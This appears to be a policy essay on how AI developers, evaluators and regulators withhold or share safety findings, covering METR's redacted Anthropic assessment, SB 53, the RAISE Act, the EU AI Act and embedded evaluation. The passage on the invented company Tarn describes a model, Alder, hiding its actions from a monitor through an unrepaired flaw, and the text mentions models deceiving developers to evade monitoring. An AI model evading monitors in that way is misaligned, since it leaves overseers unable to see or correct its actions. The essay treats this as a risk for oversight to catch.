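The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions for the policy's threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress". The company must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI automation, rather than growth in computing power or some other input, must also plausibly be the cause. Readers would have concluded from the public report that the company was below the threshold, and from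 the private one that it might already be above it.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the indicator and the data behind it, but the sentence about exceeding a factor of two seems unlikely to have helped an adversary. A rival that learned the figure was "about two" instead of "below two" would know nothing more about how to achieve it. The sentence had very little effect on *H*, but omitting it hid the most important uncertainty in that part of the report from its intended readers.

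METR's access revealed the difference, but only in November. Anyone who had to make a decision about Anthropic in September or October had only the more reassuring wording.

### What METR saw in the autumn

METR's November assessment came out of a much deeper investigation, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

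METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but under the agreement Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR had no veto. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

This right to announce a redaction is valuable because readers would otherwise have taken the published evidence for METR's whole case and thought the case weaker than it was. METR also published a table of what it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in how efficiently a company turns computing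 power into capability), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 | An index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast | Intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% | Accounts from staff, and METR's statement that growth in training compute was not the cause | Most of the reasoning behind the estimate |
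| No known bottleneck would stop progress from accelerating further | The conclusion | Details of the bottlenecks and forecasts |

The published evidence for the first conclusion is substantial but consistent with a wide range of increases. The 95% confidence interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, but it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. With other reasonable assumptions about the data, the central estimate could be as low as 1.1 or as high as 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase. A sceptic who had only the published figures could reasonably conclude that progress had hardly accelerated.

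METR was more confident than that because of what it had seen in private, so readers have to trust its judgement on the most important point. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. It also reports METR's acknowledgement that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. These facts don't suggest that METR's conclusions are wrong, but Cotra's third benefit would help outsiders assess such pressures.

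METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so this evidence was never produced. Chan and colleagues rate such figures as highly sensitive, so Anthropic may have had a commercial reason. But METR could have reported whether the company was keeping to a stated minimum without publishing the figures.

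### What outsiders did with the published part

Cotra, who had neither worked on the assessment nor seen the unredacted text, used the public findings to estimate how much AI was speeding up individual researchers. Progress in capabilities comes from more computing power and better methods. If overall progress has doubled while computing power is growing no faster than before, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra puts the figure at two to three times.

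Developing new methods requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each. With the same computing power, making methods improve three times as fast would then take nine times as much labour, and twice as fast would take four times as much. Cotra thinks the current figure may be around ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

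This illustrates the second benefit of open evidence, because someone outside the project used a published number to work out a consequence that others could then dispute. The calculation assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, which is a guess. If labour had a weight of only one-third, progress would grow with the cube root of labour, and the same acceleration would require 8 to 27 times as much labour. The right weight depends on how badly a shortage of computing power holds researchers back. Anthropic's redactions include the details of bottlenecks, so outsiders have less evidence for choosing that weight.

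The redactions also make it harder to check whether Anthropic has met the safety threshold, which depends on the speed of progress and its cause. Outsiders can partly check the speed, but METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause are redacted. Cotra thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic stated in its amended securities filing of November 10 that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, but its forecasts are also withheld.

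In METR's case, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other scientists have more to add when even the people closest to the data disagree about what it means than when the answer is obvious. This is a reason to publish ambiguous data, although doing so could also cause confusion.

### Anthropic and the Commons committee

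On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, wrote to Pip White, who leads Anthropic's work in Britain and Ireland. He asked for the full assessment by December 4 or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the day of the deadline to provide the full report or the omitted information. She said that Anthropic could not provide either because the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. She gave this explanation for the redactions as a whole and did not justify them individually. She accepted that they make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and described this as a trade-off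 the company was still assessing.

Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He also wrote that White's reasoning reinforced his concern that frontier companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

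Anthropic has a better case against publication than Byrne's last remark suggests. METR warned that AI may soon improve faster than people can manage. If the redacted pages show which methods produced that speed, publishing them could spread the problem they document. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

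Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. A company that admits no evaluators has nothing to redact and receives no letters about redactions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He also suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full version.

*C* depends on what the redacted report is compared with. Outsiders lose most of METR's best evidence if the alternative was a full report, but if the alternative was no report, they lose nothing and gain a conclusion. The right comparison depends on what Anthropic would have done without the power to redact, which only Anthropic knows.

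Byrne's second request offers a third option, giving the committee a confidential copy, and Anthropic's case for refusing it is much weaker. Suppose that publishing the redacted material would certainly give it to rivals and do 10 units of harm. If a confidential copy has a 2% chance of leaking, giving it to the committee adds only 0.2 units of expected harm. The risk may therefore justify refusing to publish the material but not refusing to share it confidentially, since the expected harm is 50 times smaller.

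Anthropic could reply that other committees would follow the first. If 20 legislatures each got a copy with the same independent 2% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the expected harm would be 3.3 units. Members of Parliament might also need technical advisers to make sense of estimates of algorithmic progress, which would add readers. These are reasons to limit the number of copies and control how people read them. White's letter does not contain this argument; it responded to a request for the full report and did not discuss confidential access.

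### Security or competition

In October, Anthropic had given two reasons for not publishing all its safety information: some could help malicious actors, and some, such as information on computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. White's letter cites only the second reason and claims that the information could accelerate other developers.

That claim concerns security as well as competition only if the information would reach a careless developer or a hostile state. White did not say which developers she had in mind. Swire's 2006 article on a related problem treated the security reasons for disclosure separately from the competitive ones, because a company's interest in secrecy may differ from that of its customers.

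A rough sorting of what Anthropic withheld in August and November looks like this:

| Withheld | Who could use it | Strongest ground for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Rivals and states deciding where to invest | Competition, with some security value |
| Details of bottlenecks | Rivals facing the same ones | Competition, with some security value |
| Forecasts for future models | Rivals planning their own releases | Competition |
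| The remark that a factor of two was plausible | Hardly anyone | Neither |

None of the four would help an ordinary malicious user build a weapon or break a safeguard, so the usual examples of dangerous oversight data do not support these redactions. The security case for withholding the first two is the strongest because a proliferator could act on them, but it depends on how specific they are. A rival would learn little from a statement that algorithmic progress has doubled, but a breakdown showing that most of the gain came from one change to training might save it months.

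Anthropic alone decides which redactions serve the stated aim. According to Brinsa, METR recorded the company's rationale without endorsing it. Readers would have had better grounds for accepting the redactions if METR had been able to certify that each one was necessary. METR (2026) saw the unredacted text in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and covered the redactions in its findings.

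Secrecy weakened METR's conclusions much less in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions beyond what the text noted. Anthropic's conduct in November was not necessarily a step backwards, because the two projects had different subjects. The spring report was about whether AI agents could escape their developers' control. The autumn assessment was about how fast a company was improving its products, which is also what its competitors most want to know. Commercial secrecy will therefore tend to be strongest in studies of AI's effect on AI research, the subject on which METR found the most alarming results.

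A simple model shows when withholding such evidence would fail the net cost premise. Suppose there is a 10% chance that METR's conclusion about Anthropic is seriously wrong in a way that matters for safety, and that open scrutiny would catch half of such errors. If an uncaught error would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm from secrecy is 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 units. Publication would then be worthwhile if it did less than 5 units of harm by helping rivals. Nobody has reliable figures for these quantities, but the February survey shows that mistakes occur in the evidence for safety claims, so the chance of a serious error in METR's conclusion is not close to zero.

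### The American testing framework

Governments also withhold findings and the rules for producing them. In June 2026, CAISI reportedly received an order to stop publishing its reports on what models can do. It had published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. Keeping such a report secret would protect little, because anyone can download those models' weights and a rival or foreign state could run the tests itself. Results on unreleased American models would be more sensitive. An agency generally needs no legal ground to stop publishing, because the Freedom of Information Act requires it to justify secrecy only when someone requests a record.

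*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the US government has a security framework for judging which frontier models companies can release, and that almost nobody outside the government knows its contents. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested records about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for them. In September 2026 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages with nearly all the text redacted. The pages revealed little more than that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

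The Act requires each redaction to rest on one of nine exemptions. Marcus does not mention which ones the office cited, or report any argument that harmless passages would become dangerous in combination, so this case should not count as a mosaic claim. Agencies can also withhold internal deliberations and confidential business information, but these are different grounds that a court would have to examine separately.

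Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer for Protect Democracy, objects that only a few of the most powerful people in politics and business know the terms, criteria and justifications for the government's actions. She expects this secrecy to lead to corruption and abuse, and to mistakes that more openness would prevent. In September she expected to agree soon on a schedule for releasing further records.

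The objection to withholding is strongest for the criteria. A framework of this kind probably contains test questions, descriptions of how to attack a model, and criteria for deciding whether it has passed. There is good reason to hide the questions and any working attacks. An attacker gains little from knowing how dangerous a model has to be before the government objects, but scientists need that information to judge whether the threshold is right. Developers also need to know something about the criteria to meet them. If they have that knowledge, secrecy mainly keeps the criteria from the public and smaller competitors.

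California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their own thresholds. A Californian can therefore read how Anthropic judges whether a model is too dangerous, but not how the federal government makes that judgment.

### New models and the British testers

Findings can also be lost because the testing that would produce them never happens. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Just over two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would deny the institute access to new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

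Developers were also reportedly asked to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. If that request explains the companies' decisions, the reason was an American wish to go first, not commercial secrecy or a flaw in the institute's security. There may be a security case for the request, since early results on an unreleased model could show a foreign government what American companies are about to be able to do, and results might leak from any additional tester. But Britain is an ally whose institute has tested more than 30 systems, and anyone making that case would have to explain why the institute had suddenly become a greater risk. The companies needed no legal ground to withhold a model, because submission was voluntary.

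The British government gives a more positive account. In *USA* (2026), a written answer published by UK Parliament, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said on December 3 that the institute had good relations with Anthropic and other developers and was still testing "the world's most capable models" before release. He did not name the models or say whether the institute tests all of them. His answer is compatible with the September reports if the institute regained access later, or if it had access to only some new models.

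The institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so it would probably have found some in the models it did not receive. Testing before release lets a developer fix such vulnerabilities while hardly anyone outside can exploit them. If testers get access only at release, attackers start looking for vulnerabilities on the same day they do.

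## What the law lets developers and regulators keep secret

METR's access to Anthropic and the British institute's tests were voluntary, so the companies could set many of the terms. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act make some disclosure compulsory. Under all three, a regulator gets information that the public does not.

### California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the most extensive duties.

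A large developer must publish a safety framework. Whenever it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model gave expert help with a biological weapon. The definition applies a version of the unavailability premise by excluding information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

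The company may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A company can redact on national security grounds even if no official has classified the information.

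Separately, developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

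The public cannot obtain either kind of report under California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed.

SB 53's redaction rules apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. METR's November assessment was voluntary, so Anthropic apparently had no duty under the law to justify its redactions.

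### New York

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act copies California's grounds for redaction almost word for word, along with the duties to explain redactions and keep the originals (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Both laws also cover models that a company uses only internally (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

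New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also write further rules. The Act specifically mentions rules requiring companies to report or publish information after a critical incident, so New York could later make public some of the information that California keeps confidential.

The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from public records requests, but the exemption contains a drafting error. It describes the assessments as reports made under section 1421, although the duty to send summaries of them is in section 1422. Someone who wanted the summaries could argue that the exemption does not cover them. The argument would probably fail, since the Act elsewhere requires the office to receive the summaries confidentially and limit access to them, but the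 error would be easy to correct.

### The European Union

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories report their risk assessments, safety measures and serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

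The AI Office receives some information that the American states do not ask for. A company that signs the code must estimate in its framework when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built. Anthropic withheld similar forecasts from METR's public report. Under the code, companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where this is needed to deal with systemic risk, but they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards.

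Article 78 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, governs how regulators handle the information they obtain. Authorities must protect trade secrets, public and national security, and their own investigations. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. A separate regulation from 2001 lets the public request documents from EU institutions. The Commission can refuse these requests to protect public security or commercial interests, but it can't refuse on commercial grounds if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

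Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78's protection of trade secrets could undermine oversight, and proposes giving regulators confidential but enforceable access. The wording of Article 78 partly supports this objection, because a company could dispute whether a broad request is "strictly necessary". But most of Article 78 restricts what authorities may do with information after they get it, and it does not make a trade secret a reason to refuse a request.

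The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which aims to simplify compliance. Its changes include a lighter duty to train staff in AI and a ban on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

### Trade secrets in federal hands

Federal agencies such as CAISI hold developers' records too, and anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 is the most relevant protection for companies. It covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the government.

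The Supreme Court broadened the exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. The Court rejected the decades-old test of whether releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm. Commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A 2016 amendment still requires agencies to foresee some harm from releasing a record before they withhold it.

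The national security exemption depends on an official's judgement that disclosure could damage the country, whereas Exemption 4 depends largely on how the company treats its own information. A developer can make Exemption 4 easier to satisfy by keeping more of its records private. It can also publish its trade secrets whenever it likes, but not classified information. A rival that discovers a trade secret independently does not break the law by doing so.

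Exemption 4 covers only information an agency obtained from others, so it generally does not protect results that CAISI produces itself, except for passages that reveal what a company supplied. CAISI would need another exemption to withhold the rest.

American trade secret law expressly includes compilations. A company can claim a collection of individually public facts as a trade secret if the collection is valuable because others lack it and the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Section 1.7(e) of the classification order requires a compilation to reveal an association between its items, but for a trade secret, commercial value can be enough. A developer's table comparing 200 published training methods might qualify, even if nothing in it would help someone do harm.

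### What Washington could change

By early December 2026, Congress had not replaced either state law. According to Jones Walker, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the state laws as an inspiration for a possible federal bill and lists similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

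SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a developer's contract with a national security agency forbade reports to the states, the contract could therefore prevail over California's reporting duty. This exception could matter more if companies do more testing under government contracts.

California and New York may both accept federal incident reporting in place of their own. California would not need a copy of each report, but New York would require developers to send it one when they report to the federal government. A federal system could therefore reduce the number of places that hold incident reports under California's rules and increase it under New York's.

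New York's exemption from public records requests also covers reports that its office sends to other government bodies, but a state law cannot exempt a federal agency from the Freedom of Information Act. A report sent to a federal agency would need a separate exemption under that act, most likely Exemption 4.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Enforcement since August 2026 |
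| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Risk assessments the regulator gets | Summaries on internal use | Summaries on internal use | Reports on each model, and the company's framework |
| Grounds for redacting published documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Commercial sensitivity, or weakening safeguards |
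| Duty to explain redactions | Yes | Yes | None in the code |
| Unredacted version | Company keeps it for five years | Company keeps it for five years | AI Office receives the full report |
| Public requests to the regulator | Reports exempt | Reports exempt | Possible, with exceptions |
| Anonymised totals | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | None in Article 78 or the code |
| Duty to secure the regulator's copy | For internal-use reports | For internal-use reports | For all data obtained |
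| Duty to delete it | None in the law | None in the law | When no longer needed |

### Three new stores

Under each regime, the regulator holds reports in one central store. California must take "all necessary precautions" to protect reports on internal use and show them only to staff with a specific need to know. New York must take "all reasonable precautions", a weaker standard. Neither law applies these duties to incident reports, though one could describe a weakness that other models share. General state rules on computer security may give those reports some protection.

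The European rules are stricter because they cover everything the authorities collect, and the duty to delete limits how much a thief could find. But the AI Office's collection of reports is potentially the most valuable. The code's chairs expected only about 5 to 15 companies to come under its systemic-risk rules, so a single breach could expose the reports of nearly every frontier developer. The chairs also wanted the AI Office to use what it learned when working with other governments, while respecting trade secrets and security. Article 78 lets authorities exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have suitable agreements, but each exchange may create another copy.

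New York's office is still very small. It got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November it had opened registration for large developers, which must register by January 1 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The office can presumably use its parent department's security staff, but it will begin receiving sensitive reports soon after its first staff arrive.

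Copies of confidential reports could soon spread to other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange them through an existing platform for financial regulators. A dedicated channel would be safer than email, which turned the OCC's mailboxes into an archive of bank supervision. But if ten states downloaded the reports, there would be ten more copies to protect. The platform itself would also be an attractive target.

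The laws do less to protect the developer's own oversight data. Both states require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, but not how they secure evaluation results or monitoring logs. Someone could steal a company's complete file of unrepaired weaknesses without causing a reportable incident, unless serious harm followed. Companies also cannot delete some of this material, because they must keep unredacted originals for five years. Keeping the originals lets investigators check redactions, but it also increases the amount of material that could be stolen.

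### An assessment on its way to the public

Suppose an invented company called Tarn finishes an assessment of its unreleased model, Alder, in February 2027. It contains five important facts:

- Alder hid its actions from Tarn's monitor in 6 of 200 tests.
- It did so through a flaw in the monitor that Tarn has not yet repaired.
- Training took a certain amount of computing power.
- Tarn expects a model in a higher tier of risk within nine months.
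- The safety team asked for more time, and managers refused.

The six test failures are not critical safety incidents, because the definition excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it. But Tarn uses Alder internally, so by the end of March it sends a summary of the assessment to California and New York. Neither law specifies how detailed the summary must be. Tarn reports the six failures and says it is repairing the monitor, but leaves out how the flaw works, the computing power and the managers' decision. The AI Office learns about the nine-month forecast from an update to Tarn's framework, but the public has not yet been told about any of this.

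In April, Alder evades the monitor during ordinary work, and Tarn concludes that this has materially increased catastrophic risk. This counts as a critical safety incident, so Tarn reports it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Reporters ask both states' offices for the reports, and both refuse to release them.

Tarn repairs the flaw and releases Alder in June. It gives the AI Office a full model report and publishes a transparency report in the United States. The public can now read a summary of the assessment and its results, including the six failures. Tarn blacks out the computing power figure in its draft and notes that it is a trade secret. It must keep the unredacted version until 2032.

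Tarn leaves the sentence about the managers out of its summary. This omission is not a redaction, so Tarn does not have to explain it. Both states forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Tarn could reply that its summary is accurate and written in good faith.

The April incident is one of a small number counted in the yearly reports of January 2028. If each state reports a single incident for the period and a newspaper has already described Tarn's, readers can easily connect them. Readers may also learn something by comparing the states' totals. New York's law applies only to models with some connection to the state, so if California reported five incidents and New York four, the fifth might involve a model that no one develops or runs in New York. A different review date could also explain the gap, so the inference would be weak without other evidence.

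Apart from Tarn, only the AI Office might hold a detailed description of the flaw, and it would receive that description only after the repair. The state archives contain general findings, which would be much less useful to an attacker. In this example, the limited reporting duties protect the public better than the rules on guarding the reports do, but those limited duties also leave the states little evidence for checking Tarn's conclusions.

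### Candour and embarrassment

The main argument for the exemptions is that companies will tell a regulator more if competitors and the press cannot read what they disclose. *Recital 167* of the AI Act gives a different reason for confidentiality, to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between national and EU authorities. The code of practice comes closer to the first argument because, under it, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

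Even when reporting is compulsory, regulators depend on companies to be candid. California's incident form asks for only "a short and plain statement", so a company can comply in three careful sentences or volunteer much more detail. An engineer who admits that nobody understands why a monitor failed gives the regulator an important warning, but might leave it out if a rival could quote it to customers the next week. Some banks reportedly shared less with the OCC after its breach, which suggests that companies respond to the risk of exposure. This evidence is only indirect, because those banks feared intruders, not public records requests.

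Confidentiality also does not protect a company from the state. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company worried about enforcement may write cautiously even if the public never sees the report.

Critics can object that the California and New York exemptions cover whole reports, whatever they contain. Neither state copies the federal rule that agencies must release the parts of a record they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and neither sets a date when the secrecy ends. An incident report with no trade secrets and no details useful to an attacker stays secret as long as one that describes a working attack.

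California's stated reason does not justify secrecy that broad. The legislature found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Disclosure can't compromise a response that has ended, and whether it threatens public safety depends on what the report contains. The state could address both concerns by releasing an edited report once the company has fixed the problem. New York's office may be able to require something similar under its power to make rules about information after an incident.

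Under both state laws, the company initially decides what to redact from the documents it publishes, and nobody has to approve its decision. Embarrassment is not a permitted ground for redaction, but neither law explicitly bans using secrecy to prevent it, as Obama's classification order does. Members of the public cannot sue over a redaction under either law, although they can sue a federal agency for withholding a record. Only the attorney general can challenge a redaction, by arguing that it is unnecessary and makes the document non-compliant.

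People can easily mistake a risk of embarrassment for a security risk. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) favours more access for outside evaluators. Yet its list of "security risks" includes damage to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour by its models became public, alongside leaks of methods for bypassing safeguards, even though only the leaks would help an attacker.

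Insiders provide one check on false labels. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law. Redacting something without a permitted reason could count as a violation. The legislature removed contractors from this protection while amending the bill. An outside evaluator who had seen both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report might be best placed to notice an improper redaction, but would have to rely on other laws for protection.

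## How outsiders can check a developer without exposing its records

The summaries that regulators in California and New York receive will often contain too little detail to check a company's conclusions. Outside checkers need to see more, but each copy of the records that leaves the company must also be protected. Evaluators can reduce this conflict by reading the records where they are kept, or by seeing only the part that a particular test requires. Sometimes a computer can do the checking and release only the result.

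### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace in its offices and use of its internal tools. Their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

These evaluators read records and question staff, then write a report for publication. Anthropic cannot block the report, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers and information about model architectures as examples. Anthropic decides which passages fall into these categories. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified,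 as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

This arrangement weakens the premise that outside checks expose a developer's records. If the records stay on Anthropic's machines, more people can read them without a second collection being set up elsewhere. An intruder at METR would find only what the team had copied or written down outside Anthropic's machines.

The remaining danger is that evaluators could reveal what they remember. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the negotiations who said AI companies feared embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But an engineer with doubts about a monitor may say less when a colleague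 is listening, and the ban would prevent evaluators from comparing two companies' monitors first-hand in the same month.

The terms for publication have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the categories announced three weeks earlier. That project began in August, so the broader right may come from an earlier agreement. In November, Anthropic redacted forecasts and details of bottlenecks, which the announced examples would not obviously cover. METR's next report from inside the company will be a better test of the narrow categories.

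METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, and it wants the same right to disclose redactions that it had in November.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how an evaluator can judge redactions. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and considered four things:

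- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the redactions small and, on balance, justified, but recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted evidence about how much more capable Claude Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Anthropic then added to the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods. The public version still omitted the figure itself.

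Even a well-placed evaluator depends on the company's honesty. For the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind METR's assessment, but could not publish the answers. An embedded evaluator can check such answers against internal logs or ask a second employee. This makes a false answer riskier for the company, but the evaluator still cannot prove that nobody deleted a record or discussed a problem only in person.

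More evaluators will soon face these difficulties. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The company acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Levels of access

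Many tests require much less than an employee's access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they believe match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU code of practice:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs only | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
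| AL3 | All internals, and permission to fine-tune | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

The second level can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a dangerous "yes" once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only outputs needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An evaluator who sees the model's probabilities can read the 0.1% from a single attempt. But a skilled evaluator can also use the probabilities to work out details of the model's size and architecture, which the developer may want to hide.

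Graded access weakens the usefulness premise because someone who steals from an evaluator gets only what that evaluator needed. Charnock and colleagues suggest protections used in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which files, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. All of these take staff time. Evaluators also need time, and Charnock and colleagues note that the British institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

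An evaluator with too little access may conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability when the test merely failed to bring it out. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluations of agents have to be hard to game, since agents choose their own strategies and behave less predictably. Access to the model alone may not be enough either. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, pointed out that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

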